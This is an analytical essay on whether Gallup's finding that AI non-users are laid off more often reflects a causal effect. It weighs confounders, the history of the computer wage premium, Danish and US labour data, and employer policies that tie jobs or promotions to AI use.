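With k = 6, s = 0.7 and t = 0.1, the ratio is 4.5/1.5, or 3. The ratio can never exceed k or s/t. For role alone to produce a threefold gap, the riskier role must therefore carry at least three times the risk (k) and be at least three times as common below the threshold as above it (s/t). Both numbers must be well above three unless one of them is very large.

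AI use seems to differ less between roles than it does in the example. Makridis found that about 57% of people in computer and mathematical occupations were frequent AI users in early 2026, compared with a little over 20% in office and administrative occupations. The example can use these figures because James and Pendell saw the same pattern in technology when they compared frequent users with everyone else. If 57% of engineers and 22% of recruiters and support staff were frequent users, and layoff rates stayed the same, people who were not frequent users would be about 1.8 times as likely as frequent users to lose their jobs. For that ratio to reach three, recruiters and support staff would need more than forty times the engineers' layoff risk, which is not believable.

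These occupations are broad and cover every industry, so roles inside technology companies could differ by more or less than this. But role doesn't have to explain all of the 3.4 odds ratio that Gallup's technology figures imply, because timing could account for a ratio of about 1.7. The revised example has an odds ratio of about 1.9, and multiplying the two gives 3.2. If the riskier role carried only three times the risk instead of six, the product would be about 2.5. Timing and role together could therefore explain most of the technology gap, but only under fairly generous assumptions about both.

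### What Gallup did not adjust for

The controls that James and Pendell list leave out role within an industry, seniority, employer, remote work and performance. Makridis's figures show how much frequent AI use varies with some of these traits. ("Individual contributors" are employees who don't manage anyone.)

| Group | Frequent AI users, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Low 40s (%) |
| Individual contributors | Low 20s (%) |
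| Business and finance occupations | About 44% |
| Personal care and transport occupations | Below 15% |
| Household income of $180,000 or more | Nearly 46% |
| Household income below $48,000 | About 19% |

Leaders use AI about twice as often as the people under them, which could help explain the layoff gap if managers were also less likely to be laid off. But James and Pendell found that managers made up 11% of laid-off workers and 9% of the workforce, a difference small enough to be chance. Seniority therefore probably doesn't explain much of the gap in the workforce as a whole.

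The laid-off group also resembled the workforce in broad job type, with technical and professional staff making up 37% of both. This is less reassuring for the technology result, because Gallup's category covers desk-based jobs in general and probably includes both engineers and recruiters. Technology companies could have cut recruiters much more deeply than engineers without Gallup finding any difference between broad job types.

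The type of employer matters too. Nearly 38% of federal employees told Gallup that their employer was letting people go, compared with 17% of employees at for-profit companies. In mid-2025, according to Makridis, frequent AI use was around the mid-teens in percentage terms in the federal government and about 21% in the private sector. Federal cuts would therefore have added people who used little AI to the laid-off group, even if the reasons for the cuts were purely political or budgetary. This is a real case of the problem in the software company example. However, it is unlikely to explain much of the overall gap, because federal employees are a small part of the workforce.

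Jones found that AI users are also more likely to already hold what Gallup calls quality jobs. Gallup defines these as jobs with fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, room to grow, a say in decisions and a sustainable schedule, and finds that 41% of US workers have one. The definition doesn't include job security, so showing that quality jobs are less prone to layoffs would take separate data. A similar pattern appears in Denmark, where workers who took up chatbots were already earning more than those who didn't.

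*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, also found that the time workers said AI saved them rose steeply with education, income and seniority. It counted 45% of workers as using AI at least monthly, but only 33% as both using it that often and saving at least an hour a week. So roughly a quarter of these users saved less than an hour a week. If they were also less likely than non-users to be laid off, saved time could hardly be the reason.

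Performance is the hardest trait to adjust for, because a survey of workers can't measure it well. Good workers may take up new tools sooner, and employers may prefer to keep good workers. AI users would then be laid off less often even if the tools did nothing for them. But adjusting for workers' current performance could hide a real benefit if AI had improved their work. The right comparison would use their performance before they started using AI, which an employer might have on file but Gallup almost certainly doesn't.

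Most occupations should have enough AI users and non-users for a researcher to compare their layoffs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked AI use to detailed occupations in a national survey and found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI. Role explains some of who uses AI, but people doing very similar work still differ a lot in whether they use it.

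### Confounders that could hide a gap

Leaving out a trait can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose not using AI doubles the risk of layoff for both remote and on-site employees at a company. The company lays off 7% of AI users and 14% of non-users among its remote staff, but only 2% and 4% among its on-site staff. If 800 of its 1,000 remote employees use AI but only 200 of its 1,000 on-site employees do, the company lays off 60 of its 1,000 AI users and 60 of its 1,000 non-users. Both layoff rates are 6%, so the overall figures don't show the doubled risk.

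Remote work could be having a similar effect in Gallup's data, where fully remote workers are 25% of the laid-off but 13% of the employed. If laid-off people were 4% of the laid-off and employed combined, about 7.4% of fully remote workers would be out of work after a layoff, compared with 3.5% of everyone else.

It is less certain that fully remote workers also use AI more, because James and Pendell don't report how much these workers use it. Kemp offers only indirect evidence, noting that leaders more often work in "knowledge-based, remote-capable roles", where AI has clear uses. People in remote-capable jobs don't necessarily work entirely from home, but higher AI use among fully remote workers is a reasonable guess.

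Even so, the effect would probably be small, because only about one worker in eight is fully remote. If 70% of fully remote workers used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 50% of all employed workers, ignoring remote work would make a true risk ratio of 1.8 between non-users and everyone else look like 1.6. The effect would be large only if nearly all fully remote workers used AI. If all of them did, a true ratio of about 3.4 would look like 1.6. Such widespread use is unlikely, since about 18% of workers did not use AI even in the technology industry.

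Staffing changes at employers that have adopted AI are harder to interpret because they affect Gallup's comparison in opposite ways. Employees there reported both cuts (23% against 16%) and hiring (34% against 28%) more often than employees elsewhere. More cuts would put more AI users in the laid-off group, while more hiring would put more of them in the employed group and make AI users as a whole look safer.

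At organisations with 10,000 or more employees, workers were more likely to report cuts and less likely to report hiring if their employer had adopted AI. Where it had, 33% reported cuts and 30% reported hiring, compared with 23% and 36% where it had not. AI users at large employers may therefore have faced a higher risk of being laid off because of where they worked, which would make any protection from using AI look smaller than it was.

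However, these percentages measure how many employees reported cuts at their company, not how many people were laid off. An employee can report cuts whether the company dismissed 50 of its 50,000 people or half its staff. Without knowing how many people each employer let go, nobody can calculate how much of the gap these cuts hide.

### People without access and people who decline

Gallup's definition of an AI non-user includes a warehouse worker who has no computer, an accountant whose employer forbids chatbots, and a programmer who has been offered a chatbot and doesn't want it. Only the programmer is clearly choosing not to use AI. If workers like the other two lose their jobs more often, the cause may be their role or their employer, and advice to use more AI won't help them much.

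Many workers have an employer that doesn't provide AI. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 47% of employees in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026 said their organisation had adopted it, while a third said it hadn't. The remaining fifth presumably didn't know. But 52% of employees used AI that quarter, so at least 5% used it without saying that their employer had adopted it.

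AI use also varies with the kind of work. An Ipsos poll in *AI at Work* (2026), published by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of Gallup's polling, reports that people were most likely to use AI when it fitted the way they already worked and their employer supported it.

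Makridis found that employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent AI users, after adjusting for demographic traits and several measures of how well they thought their workplace was run. This makes the employer a strong candidate for a confounder, because a company with a clear plan for AI may also be better managed or growing faster. But some of the 27-point difference may arise because the answers come from employees, and people who use AI every day are more likely to know their employer's plan.

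*As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to use it* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes a group of employees who remain sceptical of AI. But James and Pendell don't separate people who choose not to use AI from those without access to it, so their figures can't show whether declining to use it carries any extra risk. To find out, Gallup could compare layoffs among users and non-users in the same role whose employers provide AI. Even then, the people who decline might differ in other ways. For example, someone who plans to leave within the year has less reason to learn a new tool and perhaps to impress the boss.

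### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists had a very similar argument about computers in the 1990s. Krueger (1993) estimated in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* that American workers who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who did not. His 1991 working paper of the same title shows how the estimate shrank with each added set of controls. The 1989 figures cover more than 13,000 workers in the government's monthly household survey, 37% of whom used a computer at work.

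| Controls | Extra pay of computer users, 1989 |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal traits | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 17.6% |
| The same, with 44 narrower occupations instead | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 11.4% |

Controls removed 70% of the original difference in pay. Adding occupation to Gallup's controls might also shrink the layoff gap between AI users and non-users, though there is no reason to expect it to shrink by the same proportion.

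Krueger wasn't sure he should control for occupation. Computer skills might have helped people get into better-paid occupations, so controlling for occupation could remove part of the benefit of those skills. Similarly, if a support worker learns to use AI and moves into a safer role as a result, comparing people only within roles would miss that benefit.

To test whether computers were really the cause, Krueger tried four approaches:

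- Krueger compared computer use at work with computer use at home. If computer users were simply more capable people, using one at home should have predicted higher pay about as well. People who used a computer only at work earned roughly 18% more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned 7% more. This helps to rule out differences between people, but not differences between jobs.
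- Looking only at secretaries, Krueger found that those who used computers earned about 6% more in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. This is the closest parallel to comparing AI users and non-users in the same role. The difference was smaller than for all workers, but it didn't disappear.
- In a separate survey of young workers who had finished their education at high school, adjusting for test scores, school grades and family background hardly changed the premium, which stayed at around 11%.
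- Krueger also checked whether pay rose faster in age groups where computer use had spread faster. The estimated benefit was even larger, but it was very imprecise, changed a lot with small changes to the model, and failed a statistical test of the method's assumptions.

Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. Of the 83 that answered at least some questions, nearly all said that employers would pay secretaries more for computer skills, and 62% trained workers before their placements began. The agencies almost always paid for this training themselves, which they would have had little reason to do if the skills were worthless. Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay, but there was a possible sign of confounding. Of all the tasks people used computers for, e-mail was associated with the highest pay, which Krueger thought was probably because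 senior executives used it a lot.

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) examines the same kind of question using three large German surveys. Computer users in Germany earned a wage premium very similar to the American one, but there were also large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work, and for people who worked sitting down. Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers were hardly paying extra for that skill. More likely, people who write and sit at work tend to have better-paid jobs, and the same could be true of people who used computers.

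*Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later critique, points out that Krueger's premium for computer use was about as large as the return to two years of schooling. Learning to use a computer at work seems unlikely to have taken the equivalent of two years at school, so other differences between workers probably inflated the estimate. According to Spitz-Oener's *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, research on computers and pay practically stopped after the pencil result. She reopened the question with a newer round of the same German data.

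DiNardo and Pischke showed that comparing users with non-users, even with many controls, can produce a large apparent benefit from a tool that almost certainly has none, such as a pencil. They did not show that computer skills were worthless. Gallup made the same kind of comparison with fewer controls, so its result is weak evidence that using AI protects a job, but it is not evidence that AI has no effect. AI also differs from a pencil in that using it well may be a skill only some workers have, as using a computer was in 1989.

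Gallup could run a version of the pencil test by asking laid-off and employed people how often they used spreadsheets or video calls at work. If technology workers who seldom made video calls were also three times as likely to be out of work, the AI result would probably reflect the kinds of jobs people held. If the gap appeared only for AI, differences between desk jobs and other jobs would be a much less convincing explanation.

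## Comparing the finding with data that follow workers over time

Better controls would make AI users and non-users more comparable, but a survey taken once can't show whether users were already less likely to lose their jobs before they took up AI. Data from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, can help answer that. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the closest study to Gallup's, linked the answers workers in Denmark gave about chatbots to official records of their jobs and pay.

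### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

In late 2024, Denmark's statistics agency invited 115,000 workers to take a survey about chatbots, and about 25,000 completed it. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. About 64% of respondents had used a chatbot at work at least once. The agency could match respondents to tax records, so Humlum and Vestergaard knew their monthly earnings, hours and occupations from well before ChatGPT's release.

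Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both comparisons are between people in the same occupation with similar age, sex and experience. The records show that the users already had this advantage before ChatGPT came out. A survey taken only in 2024 would have missed this and given the impression that chatbots raise pay.

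Humlum and Vestergaard measured what changed using difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form subtracts the earlier gap between two groups from the later one. If users earned 9% more than non-users in both 2022 and 2024, the estimated effect is zero. The subtraction removes any difference that stays the same over time, such as ability, even if nobody has measured it. It doesn't remove differences that grow or shrink for other reasons, so the estimate is accurate only if both groups' pay would have changed at the same rate without chatbots. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, and the main estimates adjust for that trend.

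After this adjustment, the data rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. There was also no detectable effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. The method could detect some changes, because it showed that users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users. By December 2024, users were working more in their latest occupation, with the difference equal to about 4% of a full-time job.

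People who are new to an occupation may find chatbots especially helpful, or chatbots may help people change occupations. Either would affect Gallup's comparison, because people who started using AI only after being rehired count as employed AI users.

Gallup's layoff figures are like the Danish pay figures for 2024 alone, with no earlier comparison to set them against.

### Job loss in the Danish records

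The earnings estimates provide little evidence about layoffs because they use logarithms of earnings, which leaves out anyone who earned nothing that month. Humlum and Vestergaard examined separately, in an appendix, whether people had a job, and again found no change for chatbot users relative to non-users. However, they present this result as a graph and don't state how large an effect it rules out.

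This part of the study is the closest to Gallup's question, but it has a serious limitation. Everyone in the sample had a job in June 2024, when the agency selected them, so the sample excludes anyone who lost a job in 2023 and was still out of work at that point. The records end in December 2024, which left only six months in which respondents could lose a job and be recorded as out of work.

A rough calculation shows what the study could have detected in that time. Suppose 3% of workers in these occupations would normally be out of work, and people who had never used a chatbot were three times as likely to be out of work as users. Then 5.2% of people who had never used one and 1.7% of users would be out of work, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. If unemployed people found work about as fast as they do in the US, around four-fifths of that gap, or 2.8 points, would have opened up within six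 months.

The month-by-month earnings estimates rule out changes of more than 3%. If the employment estimates are about as precise, a threefold difference would have been near the limit of what the study could detect. A ratio of 1.6, like Gallup's for the whole workforce, would have produced a gap of only about 1.2 points, which the study could easily have missed.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't. They followed people who had worked there since before ChatGPT, including those who later left, so the sample wasn't limited to people who still had jobs. These workers' hours changed no differently in the two groups of workplaces. The rates at which workplaces gained and lost staff didn't change differently either, and the data rule out effects on those rates larger than 0.5% of employment a month.

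Personal AI use could still have a large effect on job loss within that limit. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot where employers did nothing to promote it, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged it. If non-users were three times as likely as users to lose their jobs, and a workplace that did nothing to promote chatbots lost 1% of its staff a month, a workplace that only encouraged their use would lose about 0.7%. The study can't rule out a difference of 0.3 points.

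### Jobs with high AI exposure were already more secure

American data cover a more recent period, but they describe jobs rather than individual AI use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo used the government's monthly household survey, which interviews the same people for several months in a row. They gave each person an AI exposure score based on their occupation and an adoption score based on how often employers in their industry asked for AI skills in job advertisements.

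The table shows averages from January 2012 to May 2026. The separation rate here counts only people who went from having a job to being unemployed. It includes some people who quit and leaves out those who stopped looking for work.

| AI exposure and adoption | Share of labour force | Monthly separation rate | Monthly job-finding rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure, low adoption | 43% | 1.8% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
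| Low exposure, high adoption | 6% | 1.5% | 25.3% | 6.2% |
| High exposure, low adoption | 27% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 3.2% |
| High exposure, high adoption | 24% | 0.7% | 22.9% | 3.4% |

Workers in jobs low on both measures, such as cooks and construction labourers, became unemployed about two and a half times as often as workers in jobs high on both, such as software developers and lawyers. Ahn and Carollo's graphs show this gap in the years before ChatGPT, and the averages imply it too. The gap averaged 1.1 percentage points over 173 months, only 42 of which came after ChatGPT's release. If there had been no gap before the release, it would have had to average about 4.5 points afterwards, more than twice the average separation rate of even the least secure group.

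So the kinds of jobs in which people now use AI were already more secure when hardly anyone used a chatbot at work, which is similar to the Danish result on pay. This makes it more likely that some of the layoff gap Gallup found comes from the jobs AI users hold.

The figures don't show whether an individual's AI use matters, because a software developer who refuses to use AI still counts as high on both measures.

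Ahn and Carollo also compared the four groups from 2023 onwards, adjusting for age, sex, education and the balance of vacancies and job seekers in each occupation. The share of workers in high-exposure occupations who became unemployed each month was lower than among workers in low-exposure occupations and low-adoption industries. It was 0.42 percentage points lower in high-adoption industries and 0.44 points lower in low-adoption ones. This bears on whether AI itself makes jobs safer, because the difference was about the same whether or not the industry had adopted AI.

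If using AI protected jobs, workers in exposed occupations should have had safer jobs in industries that use more AI. They did not, though job advertisements are a rough measure of how much existing employees use AI. Employers may ask for AI skills in a few specialist roles while most of their staff never use it.

Between late 2022 and May 2026, the unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point for workers in jobs high on both measures, compared with 0.4 points for those in jobs low on both. The rise was larger for the first group mainly because their job-finding rate fell more. Separation rates rose a little in high-exposure jobs in 2025 and 2026, but Ahn and Carollo found no pronounced difference between the groups.

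Gallup's figures don't show whether AI non-users take longer to find new work, but these job-finding rates offer some evidence. In the household survey, workers in the jobs with the most AI took longer to find new work after losing a job, both before and after ChatGPT. As a result, their unemployment rate was lower by a factor of only 2.0, even though their separation rate was lower by a factor of about 2.6. If AI users also take longer than non-users to find work, rehiring would make Gallup's gap smaller than the true difference in layoffs. However, users could still find work faster than non-users from the same occupation.

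### Less hiring, not more job losses

Two larger datasets also suggest that AI has affected hiring more than layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP, and its August 2026 update covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

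This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separation rates had fallen since 2022 in both the most and the least exposed jobs. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Whether AI caused the slowdown is less certain. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18% to 9%. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

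Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared employers instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn résumés to track staff at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no such drop. Slower hiring again explained most of the decline, and junior separations fell at adopting firms relative to the others.

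One reason may be that new employees tend to leave or lose their jobs more often than established ones, so a firm that hires fewer people has fewer staff at high risk. AI users at such firms would then look safer because their employer hired fewer people, even if their own use of AI made no difference. Kemp's finding that employees at organisations with AI were more likely to report staff cuts seems to conflict with this, but Kemp counted how many employees noticed cuts, while Hosseini and Lichtinger counted departures. Their definition of AI adoption also misses firms whose employees use AI without a specialist to set it up.

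In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. Employers may have cut back on junior hiring because they expected AI to do more later, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

Gallup's comparison can't directly measure a hiring slowdown of this kind, because a graduate who never gets a first job can't be laid off. AI could be making it much harder for young people to start a career without changing Gallup's figures.

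### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) looked for an effect of generative AI on job loss across 85 groups of occupations. It measured AI use by surveying about 25,000 American workers, but took job losses from the government's household survey. Because the two surveys interviewed different people, their data could only be joined by occupation.

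Hartley and colleagues also predicted each occupation's AI use from its exposure score, which depends only on the tasks involved. They then checked whether job losses had risen more after ChatGPT's release in occupations with higher predicted use. They did not compare occupations by actual use because companies in trouble may push their staff to use AI so that fewer people can do the same work, which would make AI look as if it caused layoffs.

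For every additional ten percentage points of predicted AI use, the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, from a base of about 1.1%. The standard error was 0.12 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.10 points to a rise of 0.37, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The lower end of the confidence interval matters most for Gallup's claim, because a protective effect of AI would reduce job losses. Suppose 35% of workers use AI, and not using it makes workers 1.6 times as likely to lose their jobs. Monthly job-loss rates would have to be about 0.8% for users and 1.3% for non-users to average 1.1%. If ten more workers in every hundred took up AI, the overall rate would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, which is well inside the interval. With a threefold difference, it would fall by about 0.10 points, which is at the edge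 of the interval. This evidence therefore can't exclude a protective effect as large as the gap Gallup found across the whole workforce.

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) examined the opposite possibility, that AI had destroyed jobs without researchers noticing. American workers reported using generative AI for roughly 4% to 6% of their working hours and saving about 1.4% to 2.2% of those hours. In the most extreme case they considered, employers would have used all the saved time to reduce employment.

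In the main comparison, the extreme case would mean a response of 0.36, on a logarithmic scale, for each unit of working time spent with AI. That figure is the ratio of time saved to time spent using AI. The employment data were compatible with a response of up to 0.39, so they couldn't rule out the extreme case. Studies of this kind might have found no effect even if AI had lowered employment by one or two percent.

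This calculation assumes, among other things, that workers' AI time rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. But people have used AI for a small part of their working time, so any effect on total employment would be small compared with the error in most estimates. Gallup's gap outside technology is also small, at about two percentage points.

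### How Gallup's gap could still arise

Even precise data on occupations could miss the effect that Gallup's finding suggests. Suppose a company has 100 programmers and lays off five. If it chooses five who don't use AI, AI use has affected who keeps a job. But the programmers' layoff rate is 5%, the same as if the company had chosen at random. Neither Ahn and Carollo nor Hartley and colleagues could detect this kind of selection, because they compared whole occupations or industries.

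It would also mean that AI use protects some workers only by shifting layoffs to others. If all 100 programmers used AI, the company would still lay off five of them. Advice to use AI could then help an individual worker without reducing the total number of layoffs.

The Danish survey recorded personal chatbot use, so it could in principle detect whether employers considered AI use when choosing whom to lay off. But its records end in December 2024, and 80% of Gallup's laid-off group lost their jobs after about February 2025. If American employers began considering AI use in 2025, the Danish data would not show it.

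The gap could also arise without any such selection, partly because of the older difference in unemployment between kinds of jobs. In Ahn and Carollo's figures, unemployment averages about 6.6% for low-exposure jobs and 3.3% for high-exposure jobs, and each group makes up about half of the labour force. Suppose AI use has no effect on job loss, and 60% of people in high-exposure jobs use AI, compared with 40% in low-exposure jobs. Non-users would then be about 1.15 times as likely to be unemployed as users, because more of them hold low-exposure jobs. If the shares were 70% and 30%, the ratio would be 1.3.

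That is much smaller than the 1.6 in Gallup's raw figures for all industries, so broad differences between jobs can't explain the whole gap. But many people in the laid-off group lost their jobs when fewer workers used AI, and this alone could produce an odds ratio of 1.2 to 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.0, which includes Gallup's figure. The raw gap for the whole workforce could therefore have arisen even if AI use protected no one.

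The technology result is harder to explain this way because most technology workers are already in occupations exposed to AI. The contrast between cooks and software developers hardly applies to them. Differences between roles within technology companies could still matter, but none of these studies reports separation rates for AI users and non-users in those roles.

AI users don't seem to feel protected. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used generative AI put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, while non-users put theirs at 18%. Among users, this estimate rose with the hours they spent using it. These are only expectations, and people who watch AI do part of their job may overestimate how soon it could do the rest.

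### How Gallup could test the claim

A direct test would record people's AI use first and count layoffs afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study has come close. They used an earlier survey, from November and December 2023, to identify early chatbot users and found no change in those users' earnings relative to other workers. The official records cover the following year, so they could also show how many of the early users and non-users lost their jobs in 2024.

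Gallup could follow workers over time in the US, and for a more relevant period. Makridis has already used its panel to compare the same employees at different times and to study people who changed employers, but the outcomes were engagement and burnout, not layoffs. Frequent AI use was associated with more burnout among employees who said their organisation had no clear AI strategy. To study layoffs in a similar way, Gallup could group people by the AI use they reported while employed, then ask all of them six months later whether they had been laid off.

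To compare similar workers, Gallup would also need to know each person's role, seniority, employer size and working arrangements, and whether the employer provided AI. It could also ask everyone whether they were laid off between 2018 and 2022. If today's AI users lost their jobs less often then too, AI can't explain that earlier difference. This would serve the same purpose as checking Danish workers' pay before ChatGPT. The question would be cheap to add, though people may forget or misdate old layoffs, and younger respondents would have little work history to report.

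Even in data that follow workers over time, people who have lost a job may be less likely to answer the next survey, so Gallup would need to compare the AI use of those who dropped out with that of those who stayed. Workers who expect layoffs may also start using AI to make a good impression, or stop bothering to learn it. Using answers from six months or a year before the layoffs would reduce this second problem. But about a quarter of non-users become users between one survey and the next, so many people's habits would have changed by the time of the layoffs, which would make a real difference between users and non-users look smaller.

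The sample would be large enough to study the workforce as a whole, but not the technology industry alone. If 60% of the 23,717 employees in Gallup's sample answered both surveys, the study would include about 14,000 people. At a layoff rate of 1% a month, about 840 would lose a job within six months. If half the sample did not use AI and weighting doubled the variance, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a risk ratio of about 1.3.

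Only about 50 of the 840 would be technology workers. If a fifth of technology workers used AI less than monthly, the true ratio would have to be about four for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Combining four such six-month periods would lower the required ratio to about two. Gallup has asked about AI use every quarter since spring 2025, so by spring 2027 it should have two years of data to test the threefold ratio.

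## Looking for evidence that employers choose whom to keep by AI use

Data on whole occupations can't show whether a company that cuts five of its hundred programmers picks the five who don't use AI. Evidence of that has to come from what employers require, what they measure and how they chose people in layoffs. A few companies have dismissed people for refusing to use AI, and several more count AI use in appraisals or promotions. But most of these policies took effect too late to have influenced the layoffs in Gallup's survey.

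### Why employers might keep AI users

AI users could have a lower risk of layoff for three reasons:

- They may get more done, and employers may keep the people who get the most done.
- Managers may see who uses AI and favour those people, regardless of what they produce.
- Companies may cut the roles in which people use little AI. An individual's own use then makes no difference.

Jim Harter of Gallup didn't say whether higher output or employers' monitoring of AI use explains why non-users were more likely to be laid off, but he warned that monitoring encourages workers to game the measure. He says in The Spokesman-Review that what matters is whether AI users are more productive.

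A researcher with an employer's own records could tell the three explanations apart, because each predicts something different about the gap in layoffs between AI users and non-users.

| Test | Users get more done | Managers reward AI use itself | Companies cut roles with little AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people in the same role | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| Compare people with the same output | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
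| Look only at employers that don't track AI use | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| Look at people who run AI on pointless tasks | No safer than non-users | Safer than non-users | No safer than non-users in the same role |

The explanations can overlap. For example, a manager who can't easily measure workers' output may judge it by their AI use. Gallup could still learn something by asking workers whether their employer monitors how often they use AI, though some wouldn't know.

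Higher output among AI users could plausibly explain much of the small gap outside technology, but probably not the threefold gap within it. Suppose a company scores everyone's output, the scores follow a bell curve, and the company lays off everyone below a certain score. If, for simplicity, Gallup's percentages are treated as layoff rates, 18% of technology workers who used AI less than monthly lost their jobs, compared with 6% of those who used it at least monthly. To produce that gap, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If one standard deviation were 30% of average output, the more frequent users would have to produce about 19% more. In the rest of the workforce, where Gallup's figures are 5% and 3%, they would have to produce only about 7% more.

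In the surveys Meng and Chen drew on, American workers reported that AI saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of all working hours. If 45% of workers use AI at least monthly, as Lazer and colleagues found, these users save an average of about 3% to 5% of their time. That is close to 7% but well short of 19%. Technology workers may save more than average, and more capable workers may adopt AI sooner, which would widen the difference in output without AI having caused it. But managers don't judge output perfectly, and the less accurately they judge it, the larger the true difference would have to be.

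### Dismissals for refusing AI

One of the clearest cases of people losing their jobs for not adopting AI tools is at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard it might take several quarters to get the company's engineers to use AI coding assistants. He instead asked every engineer to sign up by the end of the week, and called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. Armstrong said that some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and that those who didn't "got fired".

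Coinbase checked whether engineers had signed up for the assistants, not how much they used them, and Armstrong's message said they didn't have to use them every day yet. An engineer could have met the deadline by signing up on Friday and never using the assistant again. Coinbase therefore fired people for ignoring an instruction at least as much as for working without AI.

Coinbase's general layoff in May 2026, which cut 14% of its staff, is a separate case because the people who lost their jobs had not necessarily refused to use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Armstrong defended the layoff partly as a way to remove layers of management.

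IgniteTech, a business software company, went much further. In *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, decided in early 2023 to focus the whole company on AI. The company paid for tools and courses, and on Mondays all staff, including sales and marketing, could work only on AI projects. Vaughan dismissed people who refused. By early 2024 IgniteTech had replaced hundreds of people, nearly 80% of its staff. Those figures don't show how many of them left because they refused to use AI.

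Vaughan found that technical staff resisted AI most, while marketing and sales staff were keen. So the people at technology companies who avoid AI may not all be recruiters or support staff.

In January 2026 Vaughan said he would do it again but did not recommend that other companies replace 80% of their staff. By June his position had hardened, and Stoller (2026), in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*, quotes him as saying that, given another chance, he would have started by replacing people. Stoller calls the dismissals layoffs, but IgniteTech hired replacements for those who left, whereas an ordinary layoff eliminates the job. Gallup let respondents decide whether they had been laid off, so its laid-off group could include people who were dismissed and replaced.

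If a 2025 survey cited by Lichtenberg is even roughly right, too many workers resist AI for employers to be dismissing most of them. The survey was by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. One in three workers, and 41% of millennial and Gen Z employees, said they had "actively sabotaged" their employer's AI rollout. Sabotage here can mean refusing to use the tools, avoiding training or deliberately producing poor work. Writer has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figures describe workers' resistance, not how employers responded.

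### AI use in appraisals and promotions

The consulting company Accenture made AI use a condition of promotion, not of keeping a job. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, reports that associate directors and senior managers must show "regular adoption" of the company's AI tools before Accenture will consider them for leadership positions. The Financial Times first reported the policy. In February 2026 Accenture began recording some senior employees' log-ins every week. A spokesperson said that serving clients well required adopting the latest tools. The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage* reports that some employees call some of the tools "broken slop generators".

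The policy does not apply to staff in 12 European countries, on US federal contracts or in some joint ventures. These exemptions would allow a good test of whether such rules affect who stays. Accenture could use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in departures among senior managers covered by the policy with the change among exempt ones. If infrequent AI users started leaving more often only where the policy applied, the policy would be the likely cause.

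In September 2025 Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, also talked about dismissals, saying the company would be "exiting" people it could not retrain in the skills it needed. That could include people who don't learn to use AI, but being unable to learn a skill is different from rarely logging in to a tool.
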